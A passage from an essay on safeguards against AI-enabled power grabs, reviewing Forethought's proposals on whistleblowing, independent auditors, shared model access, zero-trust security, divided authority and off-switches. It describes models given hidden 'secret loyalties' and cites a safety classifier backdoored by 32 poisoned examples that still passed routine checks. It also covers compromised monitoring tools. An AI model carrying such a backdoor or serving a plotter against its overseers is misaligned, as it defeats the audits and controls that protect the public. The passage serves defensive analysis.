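Employees can explain things that auditors would find ambiguous. An auditor might see that the executive office used 6,000 chips for strategy research, while an assistant knows that the research was about how to arrest legislators. An employee might also know about a hidden model or an edited dataset. Forethought calls whistleblower protection a "failsafe" for when other forms of transparency don't work.

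Kwon and Casper point out that before employees can report a problem, they have to notice it and understand why a regulator would care. Someone who cleans data or repairs servers may handle only one innocent-looking piece of a plot. Employees who do report risk their careers even with legal protection, and that protection covers few of the staff who might be asked to help.

Fewer participants also means less chance that someone talks. Suppose everyone who understands the plot has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person does so is then:

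- With 50 people: 1 − 0.95^50 = 92%
- With 10 people: 1 − 0.95^10 = 40%
- With 3 people: 1 − 0.95^3 = 14%

Colleagues influence one another, so one resignation might persuade several people to speak out, and one dismissal might silence them. Either way, automation reduces the number of people who could speak out. It also removes people who know nothing of the plot but could notice something odd, such as an engineer who wonders why a training job ran at night.

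Forethought proposes keeping separate human teams in charge of different stages of development even after AI could run all of them. Competition would make this hard to maintain without a law or an agreement among developers, because a company would be paying people it no longer needed for the work itself.

### When the auditors or the government are part of the problem

Leaders might not need to deceive auditors who depend on them for work or access. The company may also supply the auditors' tools. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, was the monitor in Lamerton and Roger's study and the investigator in *AuditBench*. If auditors used a Claude model to look for a plot inside Anthropic, the suspected plotters could have altered the model.

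That alteration might be small. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned training examples were enough to put a backdoor in a safety classifier, a program that screens a model's inputs or outputs for dangerous content. The classifier still did its normal job well enough that routine attacks on it would probably not have revealed the change. The same agenda recommends that auditors get their tools from a source independent of the system they are examining. If one company has much better AI than everyone else, auditors will have to choose between a weaker tool and one they can't trust.

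Government supervision creates a different danger. A commenter on Forethought's paper tentatively suggested that leaders might use the fear of coups to justify putting their allies in charge of AI companies. A president who wanted to use a company's models would also value an inspector with deep access to them.

A president who stood to benefit from the power grab could also make the secrecy lawful. He could classify the project and cite national security to demand access and exclude auditors. The company would then appear to be obeying the law when it refused to answer questions. State regulators might receive a summary, but they would struggle to challenge the federal government over a classified programme.

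Forethought proposes oversight by several bodies that don't answer to the same person, including legislative committees, courts and ideally allied governments. This would make it harder for one person to capture every overseer. As a model for dividing control between countries, it cites the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which the United States and Britain agreed on joint terms for developing the atomic bomb. But allies could monitor a project only if the president allowed it, and a legislature controlled by the president's party might not want to investigate.

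### Knowing about a plot without being able to stop it

Detection only helps if somebody can act on it. Davidson told AXRP that Venezuela was the best example of an executive coup from beginning to end. It had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades, but by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian. The government removed the limits on its power largely in public, so its opponents didn't lose for lack of information. But it did so bit by bit, and there was no moment when everyone agreed that the old order had ended.

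Even people with enough power to resist may fail to use it. Davidson described a tactic from Singh's study of military coups, in which the plotters call the senior commanders together and falsely announce that everyone present has agreed to the coup. Each commander may have doubts but sees nobody object, so each concludes that the others support it and goes along.

Confidential disclosure could produce the same silence. If a regulator, a legislator and an auditor each get a worrying report and don't know who else has seen it, each may wait for someone better placed to speak first. They would be in a stronger position if they knew who else had the report and could discuss it. It would also help to agree in advance how to respond to particular findings. For example, a contract could require that an executive's access to a model be suspended whenever logs of his use are missing, so that nobody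 would have to decide during a crisis whether six days of missing logs justified suspension.

### Would determined leaders remove the safeguards?

Forethought accepts that a powerful leader might dismantle many of its recommended safeguards on the way to seizing power. It argues in part that a single person can't remove all of them. A government can't rewrite a company's terms of service by itself, and a company can't abolish government oversight. If a leader tried to end a disclosure rule or take back shared authority, other powerful people would lose something and might resist.

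This is convincing if the other side is independent. It is weaker if the company's leader and the head of state are working together, since they could agree to change the contract. A government can also pressure a company without changing the contract, for example through an order like the one in June that took two Anthropic models offline.

A company's leaders can undo internal safeguards more easily than external ones, so Forethought stresses that these safeguards should interfere little with research. An executive who wants to abolish a security rule has a respectable reason if it slows researchers down, but looks suspicious if it barely affects their work. Forethought also hopes people will agree on strong rules now, before they know who will be in a position to break them.

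Forethought's other main reply is that many potential plotters may be opportunists. In its scenario, the executive acquires an obedient AI workforce before he thinks of misusing it. If he had needed three colleagues' approval to retrain a model, he might never have considered it. Forethought thinks removing such opportunities might prevent most attempts, even if someone determined could still get round the safeguards.

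There is no evidence yet on what proportion of potential plotters are opportunists, because nobody has attempted an AI-enabled coup of this kind. But an audit could deter some leaders even if it couldn't catch a brilliant conspirator, since even a modest chance of discovery matters to an executive who is already rich and influential and would lose everything if caught. It would matter much less to one who expected to lose his position anyway or believed a rival was about to seize power first.

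### Safeguards that don't depend on catching anyone

No form of disclosure can reliably expose the people who write it, so Forethought combines transparency with measures that would make a hidden plot harder to carry out.

One proposal is to **share access** to the most capable AI. If a capability is too dangerous to release publicly, Forethought would give trusted outsiders the same level of access as the company's executives and the head of state. People who defend critical systems would get hacking capabilities first, and several parties would monitor how they use them. Employees from several teams and auditors would get AI research capabilities, so that nobody could give an AI a secret loyalty too sophisticated for the others to detect.

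If a company won't share a capability at all, Forethought wants outsiders to be able to monitor how the company uses it. Unlike a report, shared access lets auditors measure the model's abilities for themselves, and it gives them a better tool for examining the company. But access to a model is much less useful without the chips to run it at full strength, and a dishonest company could share its second-best model and hide the best one. Each additional recipient also creates another opportunity for theft or misuse.

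Another measure is **security that applies even to executives**, who could otherwise demand an exception. Forethought wants several people to have to approve access to a helpful-only model, or all use of the model to go through a system that records it. It also wants more than one person to review all code that affects training. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* calls for "zero-trust governance", which here means that nobody gets access to the training process because of rank alone.

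The main difficulty is that researchers retrain models constantly, and almost any retraining could remove a model's refusals. If every small experiment needed three signatures, research would slow badly, so companies would have to reserve the strictest checks for the most capable models and the largest jobs. Forethought also suggests testing the whole arrangement by having a team try, under realistic conditions, to obtain an unrestricted model and to plant a loyalty without anyone noticing. If the team succeeded with the chief executive's normal permissions, the company would know that its security couldn't stop him from doing the same.

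An executive could still dismiss the head of security or order the rules changed, but he would have to do it where other people could see, while they might still be able to stop him. Without the rules, he could give the same instruction to an AI system in private.

Forethought would also **divide authority** so that people who notice a problem can stop it. A company would have a strong, independent board, and its employees would keep some influence over development after it is automated. Contracts between companies and governments would let each side veto especially dangerous projects. Forethought considers these contracts one of the more practical proposals because they address much of the risk and are relatively easy to introduce.

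A government might also abuse a veto by blocking a company's work to help a friendly competitor, and a company might abuse one by refusing a legitimate military request for its own political reasons. Vetoes also cause delay, which is harmful in an emergency. Forethought accepts some delay, especially for weapons. It proposes that no single person should command enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup, and that several people should have to approve orders to large groups of them, perhaps with a court able to block illegal orders. It also wants a remote off-switch that is under human control and doesn't rely on the AI's judgment. The switch could work even if every audit had missed a secret loyalty, provided the person holding it was not part of the plot.
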